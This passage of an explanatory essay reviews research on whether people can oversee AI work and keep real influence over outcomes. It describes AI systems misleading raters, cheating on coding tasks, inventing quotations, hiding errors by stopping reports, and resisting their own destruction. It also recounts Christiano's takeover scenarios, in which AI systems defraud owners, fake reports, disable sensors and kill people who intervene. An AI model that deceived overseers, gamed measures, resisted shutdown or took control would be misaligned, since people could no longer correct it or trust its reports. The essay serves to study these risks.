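Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible. The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given no passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score arguments on how good they sounded. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming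 task were also cut off, a milder form of the same fault.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading task for the general reward model and ran it again with a newer base model. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but withheld the information the repair had supplied, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result was therefore fragile even without the repair. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, which the reward models lacked.

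The critics repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. The finding that this model misled these raters therefore still stands, but it no longer supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It shows that training can have this effect when the judge has no access to the facts and can score only the report. In the repaired run, once the reward model had access to the passage, giving correct answers was an effective way to score well. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

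### Can people judge work they can't easily check?

More recent experiments have tested stronger systems and ways of helping the judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs by itself. Each person received six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a defect that the check didn't catch. The researchers had planted the defects and told all the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

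The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. They could have found all of them by reading the code or trying their own examples, but many took a passed check as proof that the work was sound. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Advanced programmers found 57 per cent of the defects and beginners found 17 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

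People seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after one where the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds more widely, a system that rarely fails visibly will get less scrutiny when it fails silently.

AI can help with the checking, but how it helps matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people and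 the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. In the drain example, the search results and quotations are like extra photographs for the inspector, and the verdict is like a recommendation to sign. As the raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. The AI's confidence was a fairly reliable guide, and the raters contributed only where it was low, so they would never have seen a sentence that the AI had judged wrongly but with confidence.

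A single persuasive AI adviser can make people's judgements less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the adviser improved. Debate is meant to prevent this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 per cent more accurate after a debate and 1.3 per cent less accurate after hearing a single adviser.

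Debate helps people judge harder material, but they still make many errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries requiring expert knowledge. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong about two times in five. On related topics their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct themselves in the same way. This matters because an AI model often stands in for the human judges during training.

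In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones as the gap in skill grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises their results from four games. At a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often among the methods they compared, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

All these experiments could score the judges because someone already knew the right answers. Careful human raters had labelled Jain's sentences, and Dissanayake and colleagues knew where the defects were. People who oversee work that no available expert understands won't have the right answers, so they can't calculate their own error rate and may have to rely on how sure they feel. In the first round of the coding study, participants were almost as confident when they had missed the silent defect (an average of 4.12 out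 of 5) as when they had fixed it (4.30).

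## What real influence over outcomes consists of

Christiano told Filan that when he pictures AI going badly, he thinks of a very rich person. On paper this person has a lot of money. They give their subordinates instructions, but somehow nothing comes of the instructions. They don't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is actually happening and never work out whom to hold accountable. Christiano settled on this picture because he doesn't expect people to push back very hard. He thought violent conflict would be more likely if people were really unhappy with the machines.

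The rich person still has nominal authority, since the accounts are in their name and nobody disputes their right to give orders. But they have no real influence, because the same things happen whatever they order. They can at least tell that something is wrong. That would change if they ordered a hospital and the subordinates sent photographs, invoices and letters from grateful patients, although no hospital existed. The rich person would then feel in control and stop looking for someone to hold accountable.

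People can also influence outcomes without having authority or feeling in control. A secretary with no authority can do so by deciding which orders to pass on. A resident's letter to the council about a dangerous junction can lead to a traffic light without the resident ever learning that it did.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, draw on psychology to explain why feeling in control is a weak guide to having control. According to one theory, the brain predicts what an action will do, and the person feels that they caused the result if it matches the prediction. This works well for moving an arm, because the person can see the arm. A council that votes on policing sees the result mostly through reports, and whoever writes them can make the result appear to match what the council expected. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems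 could take away people's real power and leave the feeling of control intact, which makes that feeling another proxy.

### A test in five parts

To find out whether people have real influence, one has to ask what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Five things must hold:

1. The options differ in ways that matter to the people choosing.
2. People understand roughly what each option would lead to.
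3. The levers work, so a decision changes what officials and machines do.
4. Outcomes respond, so the change in what they do alters the result.
5. People can revise the choice later.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. The council may choose among three policing contracts that all buy the same software. It may choose between two very different contracts after reading summaries that describe neither accurately. It may vote for foot patrols, but the order never reaches the dispatcher. The patrols may go out as ordered while the system moves its other resources in a way that leaves the streets as they were. Or the council's decision may take effect once, under a contract that gives the supplier the records and trained staff the city would need to reverse it.

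People can understand their options without being experts. A patient can choose between two operations without knowing how to perform either, provided they know what each is likely to do to them. To know that, the patient needs some source of information that the surgeon doesn't control.

The test also has to specify which outcome is meant, because people can have a great deal of influence over one outcome and none over another. A council, for example, may run its parks but have no say over its police.

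### Wishes that someone else has shaped

The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people want. If he is right, getting what they want does not prove that people have influence. Suppose residents want foot patrols, but drones would be easier for the AI policing system to run. If the system refused the request, people would notice. It could instead spend two years choosing which news and messages residents see, until most of them ask for drones. It would then carry out every vote, and nobody would complain.

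Christiano raised a similar worry with Filan about how a society works out what it wants. His concern was that a society that goes down a bad path is "by construction now happy with" where it is, and there is nobody outside it to suggest trying again.

Parents, schools and advertisers shape everyone's wishes, so if outside causes alone cancelled a person's influence, Lukes's point would imply that nobody has ever had any. Two further questions help show whether the residents have influence. Would they still want drones if they learned how they had come to want them? Would they have got foot patrols if they had kept asking? If the answer to both is no, their votes for drones are not evidence that they have a say.

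### Measuring influence in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world, or the most information that their choice of action could carry into the future:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the actions. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the scale runs from 0 bits, when actions do nothing, to log₂ N bits, for perfect control over N distinguishable states.

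Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which reliably brings about a different outcome in the city. Someone who doesn't know which button was pressed faces four possible outcomes, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which button was pressed removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. If each button works only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one of the other three outcomes at random, empowerment falls to 0.64 bits.

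Now suppose the buttons change only a screen that shows the city. The city does the same thing whichever button someone presses, so influence over the city is 0 bits. Influence over the screen is still 2 bits.

The answer therefore depends on where one measures. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, gives the usual definition, which is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors. This makes sense for a robot. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, and so can't perceive the effect of pushing it. But the definition is awkward for residents who know their city only through screens, because they would score 2 bits with either panel. The definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor"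 that selects which parts of the future count. To measure influence over the city, someone would have to select the drains and leave out the repair log.

### Measuring influence by goals

Empowerment makes no mention of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. They developed the measure to study whether AI agents would seek power, but it applies equally to people. In a simple case, give every lasting outcome a random value between 0 and 1, find the best outcome the person could reach, and repeat this for many random sets of values. Power is the average. (The full definition also discounts for delay and leaves out the value of the starting point.)

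With n possible outcomes, the average score is n/(n + 1). This gives 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two, and 4/5 for the four working buttons. Having no choice still scores 1/2 on average because a fixed outcome is sometimes good and sometimes bad, so only the part above 1/2 comes from being able to choose.

Turner and colleagues assume that the person always acts in the best possible way, which includes knowing what each button does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show what can go wrong without that knowledge. They consider an interface that always delivers the result of pursuing some other goal. Applied to the panel, this means swapping the labels so that every one of them is wrong:

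| Panel | Empowerment over the city | Average attainable value | Goals attained by someone who trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons do what the labels say | 2 bits | 4/5 | 4 of 4 |
| Buttons change only the screen | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1 of 4 |
| Every label is wrong | 2 bits | 4/5 | 0 of 4 |

When the labels are wrong, the options still differ, the levers still work and the city still responds. People lack only an understanding of the wiring, and anyone who discovered it could again achieve any of the four goals. With the screen-only panel, one goal in four comes true by luck. If the system then persuaded everyone to want that outcome, everyone would attain their goal with 0 bits of influence over the city.

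Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a second fault, in which people have plenty of influence over things that don't matter to them. Their example has four goals, seven switches and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any switch, or none, at each move. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they like. That allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would block the goals and leave the switches free. A city could similarly give residents frequent influence over something unimportant by letting them vote every week on the colour of the benches.

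Measures of empowerment and measures based on goal attainment often disagree, even in situations that weren't designed to make them disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were wrong. The rankings produced by the two measures had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Can developers make AI preserve influence?

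Mitelut and colleagues argue that intent alignment is not enough to protect human agency, by which they mean that people will still have options that are good for them and that they can pursue. They treat an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it predicts people will rate highest, given what they intend. But its recommendations also affect what people intend later. Some goals are harder to fulfil, so over time a system may do better if people come to want simple, predictable things. People may not object, because they still feel in control. In simple simulations, AI systems changed human goals drastically even when their effect on people's values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

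Mitelut and colleagues call this outcome a necessary result of optimisation, but their argument applies only to systems that are rewarded over a long period and can gain from changing their users. Their definition is also closer to training on approval than to Christiano's idea of intent alignment. A system that was really trying to do what people want would leave their wishes alone if they wanted it to. But people may never have formed a wish about this, and the system could influence that wish too, so the worry remains.

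The proposed remedy is to give AI a separate objective for preserving agency, with a penalty whenever an action makes some goal less attainable. The penalty is meant to stop large gains in one goal from offsetting the complete loss of another. But as written, the formula multiplies the penalty by the damaged goal's remaining value, so if a destroyed goal counts as zero, the penalty is also zero. Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12 and destroy the other. The total would rise from 10 to 12, so the action would score higher than doing nothing. A penalty based on the size of the loss would avoid this.

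Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make human power the AI's main objective. For each goal a person might have, their system estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for human error. It then computes

W = log₂ Σ V²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. A free choice among four certain outcomes gives 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability: a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, which puts four outcomes within reach at even odds, is worth nothing. Adding buttons can lower the score if people start pressing the wrong ones.

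This approach partly addresses Lukes's concern, because the system counts what people could attain if they wanted it, regardless of what they want now. Persuading everyone to prefer drones would not change the score for foot patrols. But somebody still has to decide which goals count as possible, and the system doesn't protect any goal they leave out.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a person stood behind a locked door and the robot didn't know where they wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their theoretical work also predicts some careful behaviour, such as asking a person to confirm an order. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they model a person who makes a mistake one time in ten when giving or confirming an order. Asking for confirmation once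 raises the person's score for getting what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time isn't worthwhile, because the added delay outweighs the benefit of fewer errors.

For most settings of the 2026 model, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its help counts towards the person's power and destroying it would end that help for good. A system built to protect people's options could therefore stop them from getting rid of it, and so fail the fifth part of the test. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might one day start acting at random or against human power, which would reward it for making people less dependent on it. They also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave everyone worse off.

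### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that preserves its user's influence may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grid worlds. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less effect on what happened next than with an assistant that moved at random.

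The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on its abilities and objective. Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. When the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-inferring version disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of worlds and the empowerment version in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment version already expected the bystander to move at random.

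The bystander's influence was measured by what they could cause, which is a stricter test than what could happen to them. An outcome can remain possible after a person loses the ability to affect it. For example, residents with no say over policing might still get foot patrols if the system happened to choose that option.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Among 106 worlds where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent and did not change significantly in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The experiment shows that an assistant can disempower a bystander without anyone intending harm, but real towns are far more complicated than these 25-square worlds, so the percentages are little guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

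Heitzig and Potham handle conflicts between people by giving extra weight to those with the least power. In their 2025 version, no gain to one other person can offset the loss of someone's last choice between two options, but large enough gains to two others can if all three people start with one such choice. The 2026 paper gives a general rule for how strong the weighting must be. Protecting one resident's last choice against gains to a million others would require raising the weighting parameter from 1 to about 20.

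### When looking in control becomes the target

A system could game other measures of control besides turnout and consultation counts. Suppose the city scores its AI system on the share of council decisions the system carries out and the share of residents who say they feel heard. The system could raise both scores by restoring the council's influence. It could also raise them without restoring that influence, by putting only trivial questions to the vote, predicting what the council will decide and proposing that, or sending photographs of patrols that never went out.

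More careful measures also have weaknesses. A system can raise a person's measured empowerment over a screen by improving the screen, and over the world by adding switches that are of no use to them. Heitzig and Potham's score depends on the system's model of the world, its model of human behaviour and its list of possible goals, and they warn that training could make any of these convenient but inaccurate. They therefore want the system to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, since the score will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective by itself.

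They suggest monitoring influence with records of past interactions, and advise against training on the result. The method compares how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance. If there are four equally common goals and people attain theirs 70 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, the records show at least 0.64 bits of connection between wishes and outcomes. If both figures are 25 per cent, the records show no connection. Someone must also check which figure is higher, because a system that always thwarts people produces a connection too.

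This method can overestimate people's influence when the system has shaped what they want. If the system has persuaded everyone to want the one outcome it was going to deliver, everyone succeeds. An observer who still assumes that the four goals are equally common will calculate 2 bits, although the true figure is zero. The method also needs an accurate record of what people were pursuing and what happened, and a repair log written by the system itself can't guarantee that.

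### Three hard cases

A ruler who always follows the advice of excellent advisers can still have real influence if they first find out what she wants, explain the alternatives, and would carry out a different order if she gave one. Her influence depends on what would happen if she chose differently, even if she never needs to. A second ruler also follows all the advice she gets, but her advisers decide what she should want and would quietly ignore a refusal. Both rulers have the same record of advice given and accepted. The difference would show only if each ruler gave an order her advisers disliked and had someone outside their circle check whether it was carried out.

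It is harder to judge how much influence a chess player has when an AI partner makes nearly every move. Counting the player's moves doesn't settle it, since one decision can matter more than forty others. If the player picks a single move from 30 legal ones, they have almost 5 bits of influence over the position on the board. But if the partner is strong enough to win after any of those moves, the player has no influence over the result. They may still decide whether to play, when to stop or whether to aim for an elegant game, provided the partner complies. They can also dismiss the partner, but they may be unwilling to, because they will then lose if every opponent has one.

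Most citizens already fail a strict test of individual influence, because an ordinary voter has almost no effect on who governs. If a million other people voted by tossing coins, the probability of a tie that one more vote could break would be about 1 in 1,250. If each of them instead had a 51 per cent chance of voting for the same candidate, that probability would be practically zero. The voter may also understand little about the candidates and have no idea whether the winner will keep any promises.

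### The objection that people never steered history

A serious objection is that AI can't take control of the future from people if they never had it. Nobody chose the industrial revolution, and most large changes came from competition, accident and countless private decisions. Mitelut and colleagues themselves call it an unsolved question how much control people have, alone or together, over their long-term future.

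Much of people's influence over outcomes is collective rather than individual. In an election that ends 510,000 to 490,000, the voters together decide who governs, but no single voter could have changed the result. Changing it would have required 10,001 voters on the winning side to switch. An electorate can have influence without a plan for history, but it must be able to stop or change some things once their effects become visible, as electorates have done with child labour and polluted air, often after long delays.

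A group's collective influence is more than the sum of its members' individual influence. The 10,001 voters must be able to learn that others share their dissatisfaction, and the government must leave office when it loses. A system that misled residents about what their neighbours thought could prevent them from acting together, even if everyone kept their vote. Individual scores would barely change, because each resident's chance of changing the government was already close to zero. Heitzig and Potham's main objective has this weakness because it is built from individual scores. They mention in a footnote that one could instead measure the power of groups to attain shared goals.

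The objection still limits what anyone can claim, because past influence was partial, unequal and often badly informed, and many people had none. Judged fairly against that record, a society would lose real influence only if it lost its remaining ability to notice a bad course and change it together. Even then, most of its members might lose very little influence that they had ever held individually.

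## How people could lose influence while AI meets its targets

Christiano's stories of 2019 and 2021 describe how a society could lose the ability to notice a bad course and change it together while its measures keep improving. Both are about misaligned systems, which aren't trying to do what people want. (Obedient AI might also displace people, by a different route.)

### The 2019 story

*What failure looks like* begins with reasonable measures of how well institutions do their jobs. Companies are supposed to give customers something of value, and investors judge them by profit. Police are supposed to prevent crime, and the city judges them by complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Legislators are supposed to solve problems, and voters judge them by whether they seem to be solving them. AI systems then search through far more ways to score well on each measure than people could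 try.

At first, companies raise profits by serving customers well, and police reduce complaints by policing well. Christiano expects that once other methods become easier, profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, extortion, theft and winning over the regulators who should prevent these practices. In his scenario, police also hide their failures, suppress complaints, and manipulate or coerce citizens. Legislation that only seems to work loses approval if people see the remaining problems, so systems that optimise legislation for approval undermine people's ability to perceive problems and produce increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going.

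*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives a precedent from human institutions. American police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crime and, to raise their activity figures, targeted people of the same race and age as those committing crimes. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, but officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Outsiders could discover this because they could ask the officers.

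People respond to such failures by repairing the measures. A city that caught its police system suppressing complaints could survey residents directly. If the system then coached residents before each survey, the city could add hospital records of assaults. Once nobody can work out how the last measure failed, officials have to repair it by trial and error, and they keep whatever changes make things look better.

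Larger reforms meet resistance. An honest complaints office would raise the number of complaints, so a system rewarded for few complaints would score better if the office never opened. Systems rewarded for profit or approval could also score better by obstructing it, even without a common plan. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that millions of systems with different goals would mostly cancel each other out. They probably would on many questions, but they would be more likely to push the same way against a reform that lowered many of their scores at once.

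Christiano doubts that people would agree at any single moment that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, and some would join large reform movements, but most of these movements would focus on the wrong problems. Some countries might slow AI down sharply and then fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the systems' behaviour would resemble familiar corporate lobbying. The systems would also be trying to make things look prosperous, so signs of prosperity would not settle the argument. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", human values would survive as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

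### The 2021 story

The society in the 2021 story is much more careful. The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, shipping and investment funds, and robots build the data centres that train the next AI systems. Investors can't tell whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up. American officials fear that falling even a few years behind China would make their country irrelevant. At this stage people still roughly understand what is going on.

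Soon people can no longer assess a factory design, the economic forecast behind an investment, or a plan for a battle between billions of drones, so they judge all of these by results. Shareholders receive their money, products sell, account balances rise, and American cities survive in elaborate war games.

Then people discover fraud. An AI adviser has put its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory has colluded with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones have let the enemy take a city while corrupting the city's communications so that everything looked fine.

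People fix these problems. When they discover a fraud, developers train the systems on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They check the city by satellite as well as by radio. The systems learn that a good quarterly report is only a clue to whether they have met the real target, which also requires that nothing look suspicious next year. People also audit the auditors and watch their offices on camera. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it.

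These repairs work even against violent crime. At one point, owners of drones could use them to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced. New rules and more surveillance make attacks traceable, so that whoever is behind an attack pays for the damage, and AI systems learn to avoid causing it. Nobody fully understands the rules, but people know that they are safe from attack. Because nobody is dying, they also conclude that international treaties are working.

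People enjoy beautiful new homes and excellent products, and for a while they could still shut everything down, including the factories, while experts investigated. But no country could do this alone without giving up its military position, and each government can see from AI forecasts what would happen if it tried.

At first, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't show it in a way people understand. Inspectors take a factory apart, follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain and still can't tell what it is for. They have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes household goods or weapons, and that system's training has rewarded it for keeping trouble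 out of the reports.

Finally, the reporting system breaks down, and no report shows it. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. By the end, people are dead or totally disempowered. The story therefore describes a contented society without influence only in the period after people could no longer have stopped the machines and before the machines turned on them.

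One reader asked why an inspector AI would not expose the plan and collect a large reward. Christiano answered that people would train systems to give such warnings if they could understand them. The story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every possible trap. For example, the plan might depend on interactions between computer systems that nobody could check without a prohibitively expensive simulation. He called this one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

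The story was clearly never his central forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance to anything at least as extreme in each of these three respects. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them together would be between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, but they probably aren't, so this is only a rough indication.

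He expected a better outcome mainly because people would have more time. In the story, about three years pass between a somewhat strange world and runaway technological growth, while his own guess was 3 to 30 years. He also doubted that society would be as competent as it is in the story. If things went wrong, he thought, AI would probably be committing widespread fraud and theft much earlier, while people shouted at each other and civilisation collapsed. In that case, people could at least see from the measures that something was wrong.

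### The argument behind both stories

The two stories share an argument:

1. AI systems do most of the thinking that decides what happens.
2. Developers select those systems by measurable results.
3. People cannot judge the systems' work unaided.
4. Anyone who stops using the systems falls behind those who continue.
5. So control passes to the systems, and people cannot get it back.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) again describes a world in which few people understand the most important areas of activity, AI systems learn from the outcomes of their decisions, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. He doesn't consider any of this bad in itself. His optimistic futures also include a time when AI systems could disempower humanity if they all acted together, but in those futures they don't try to.

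The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that systems selected by their results will pursue those results even where they differ from what people wanted. Without that assumption, the list describes a society that doesn't understand the machines it depends on but is still well served by them.

### Would AI do most of the thinking?

*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* raises three objections. The first is that people have historically applied new methods widely, soon noticed where they gave absurd answers, and stopped using them there, and that computers did not make people stop valuing love or justice. The paper gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution within given limits. He decided to plan his diet with it and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended.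 It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

But Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar because his program only gave advice, whereas the systems in Christiano's stories act on their own and may do harm before anyone notices. One reply to the critic also suggested that the 2019 story applies only once AI is responsible for more than 90 per cent of the economy, a situation with no close precedent. Clarke likewise assumes that AI runs a very large part of the economy.

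The same assumption weakens the critic's second objection, that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s but showed no sign of the problem. Defenders of the story offered some signs, including bias in software that predicts crime, since nobody knows how to measure fairness and train for it. Rohin Shah questioned this example because he wasn't sure that people, after reflection, would prefer human bias alone if it meant more crime and higher costs. Another example was computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make users' views more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. The person who reported Russell's remarks added that, according to AI researcher Yann LeCun, Facebook had since changed this.

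Neither example shows people losing control. Later experiments, such as the one by Wen and colleagues on misled raters, show more directly that a model can win approval without doing its task, but their model was only answering questions for people who could ignore it. If loss of control appears only when AI runs nearly everything, its absence today is weak evidence against this scenario, but the scenario is also hard to test in time to respond. Clarke suggests describing the likely warning signs in advance so that institutions can act if they appear.

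Ngo compared AI with earlier machines such as engines, which far exceeded human strength while people still decided what to use them for. Christiano replied that physical power serves one long-term goal as well as another, whereas automated reasoning may be easier to apply to some goals than others, such as those that resemble the objectives used in training.

Ngo first read the 2019 story as a warning about narrow tools, which pursue a simple measure without understanding much else. He argued that such tools could not hide police failures from surveys and journalists for years, because that would take planning about as general as a human's. A system capable of such planning, he argued, should also be able to follow vague instructions. Christiano answered that he had not meant narrow tools. The systems in his story understand what they are doing, and people select them by trial and error,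 keeping whichever ones get good results. Ngo then added a note to his critique saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed that section. Christiano's clarification answers the objection that the systems would be too limited to do the damage, but it does not explain why a system that understands the difference between a measure and its purpose would pursue the measure.

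### Would systems selected by results pursue the wrong thing?

The third objection in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* is that Christiano singles out one weakness of machine learning among many. For example, it also needs huge amounts of data, but a country's economic output supplies at most a few hundred data points. So AI might improve the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies, and someone could write an equally alarming story about that.

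One reply was that most of these weaknesses should fade as the technology improves, but that the gap between what people mean and what they measure is the most likely to remain. A more capable system can learn from less data, but that does not correct the measure its developers use to judge its performance.

Two readers of *What failure looks like* were more hopeful that measurable proxies could capture what people value. Jan Kulveit suggested, though he wasn't sure, that human values might consist of easily measured goals combined with a complicated picture of the world, in which case proxies could capture them. John Maxwell proposed trying many measurements and keeping whichever works best in new situations. But someone would have to judge which one worked best, which brings back the original problem where the goal is hard to observe.

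In a discussion with Christiano about what AI systems would learn from training, Ngo pointed out that developers need so much feedback for training that they can put little effort into each piece. They can investigate much more thoroughly when they decide whether to keep using a system. A police system trained on short tasks would have had no practice in deceiving an inquiry that examined its work over several years. Ngo expected systems trained on many kinds of task to learn simply to follow instructions, and then to do so on longer tasks too.

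Christiano thought such a system might just as easily learn to do whatever the person instructing it would rate highly. The two habits would produce the same behaviour on every task where the ratings were accurate. He also expected a smaller difference between cheap and thorough feedback than Ngo did, because developers could realistically collect 10,000 past one-year plans and train on how they turned out. He thought there was a roughly even chance that results over useful lengths of time would be too expensive to use for training.

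An AI system penalized for bad behavior may learn to keep people from reporting it instead of learning to stop. In his 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a system that disables a server while trying to hide its errors, after which people notice and give it a low score. The system might learn to stop doing such things, or it might learn to make sure nobody ever reports them. Both avoid the penalty, and he said it was very unclear which one gradient descent would produce. He called this kind of failure plausible and thought that if it was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

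In 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the evidence so far was reassuring and that intent alignment was "basically happening" by default. Its author argued that developers had trained models harder and harder, and that the models had only become better at doing what people intended. In one experiment the author cited, an AI stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its colleagues. The rate of illegal trading fell to almost zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector, and the rate of lies fell from 25 to 5 per cent. The author also addressed the objection that these models were too weak to attempt anything worse, replying that they were also too weak to hide their plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen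 them planning to take over the world.

Other users of the forum disputed this picture of the models. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned document. It apparently could not read the file, but instead of saying so, it invented quotations that were exactly what the user had hoped to find. Another user cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions to say so if a task was infeasible.

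A third thought the false quotations were ordinary errors and saw no need to call them lies. The distinction matters little for Christiano's argument, because anyone who doesn't check an invented quotation will approve it if it looks right, whatever caused the model to produce it.

The 2025 post is good evidence against the idea that training on approval quickly produces hostile systems. It is weaker evidence about the assumption that Christiano's argument depends on. In the post's examples, someone could find out whether the model had lied or made the illegal trade, so doing what people wanted usually also earned a high score. Christiano's stories are about work that nobody can check in this way.

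### Could AI help people judge the work?

If people used AI to improve their own reasoning, as Shah expected, they might still be able to judge what the systems were doing. Events would then go no further than the early repairs described in the 2019 story.

People in the 2021 story have this kind of help. They are better educated than people today, and powerful AI tutors explain what is happening in the world. But their understanding grows much more slowly than the automated economy, so it covers a smaller and smaller part of what matters. Christiano assumes this difference in speed. If AI progress were slower, or AI proved as good at explaining as at inventing, Shah could be right.

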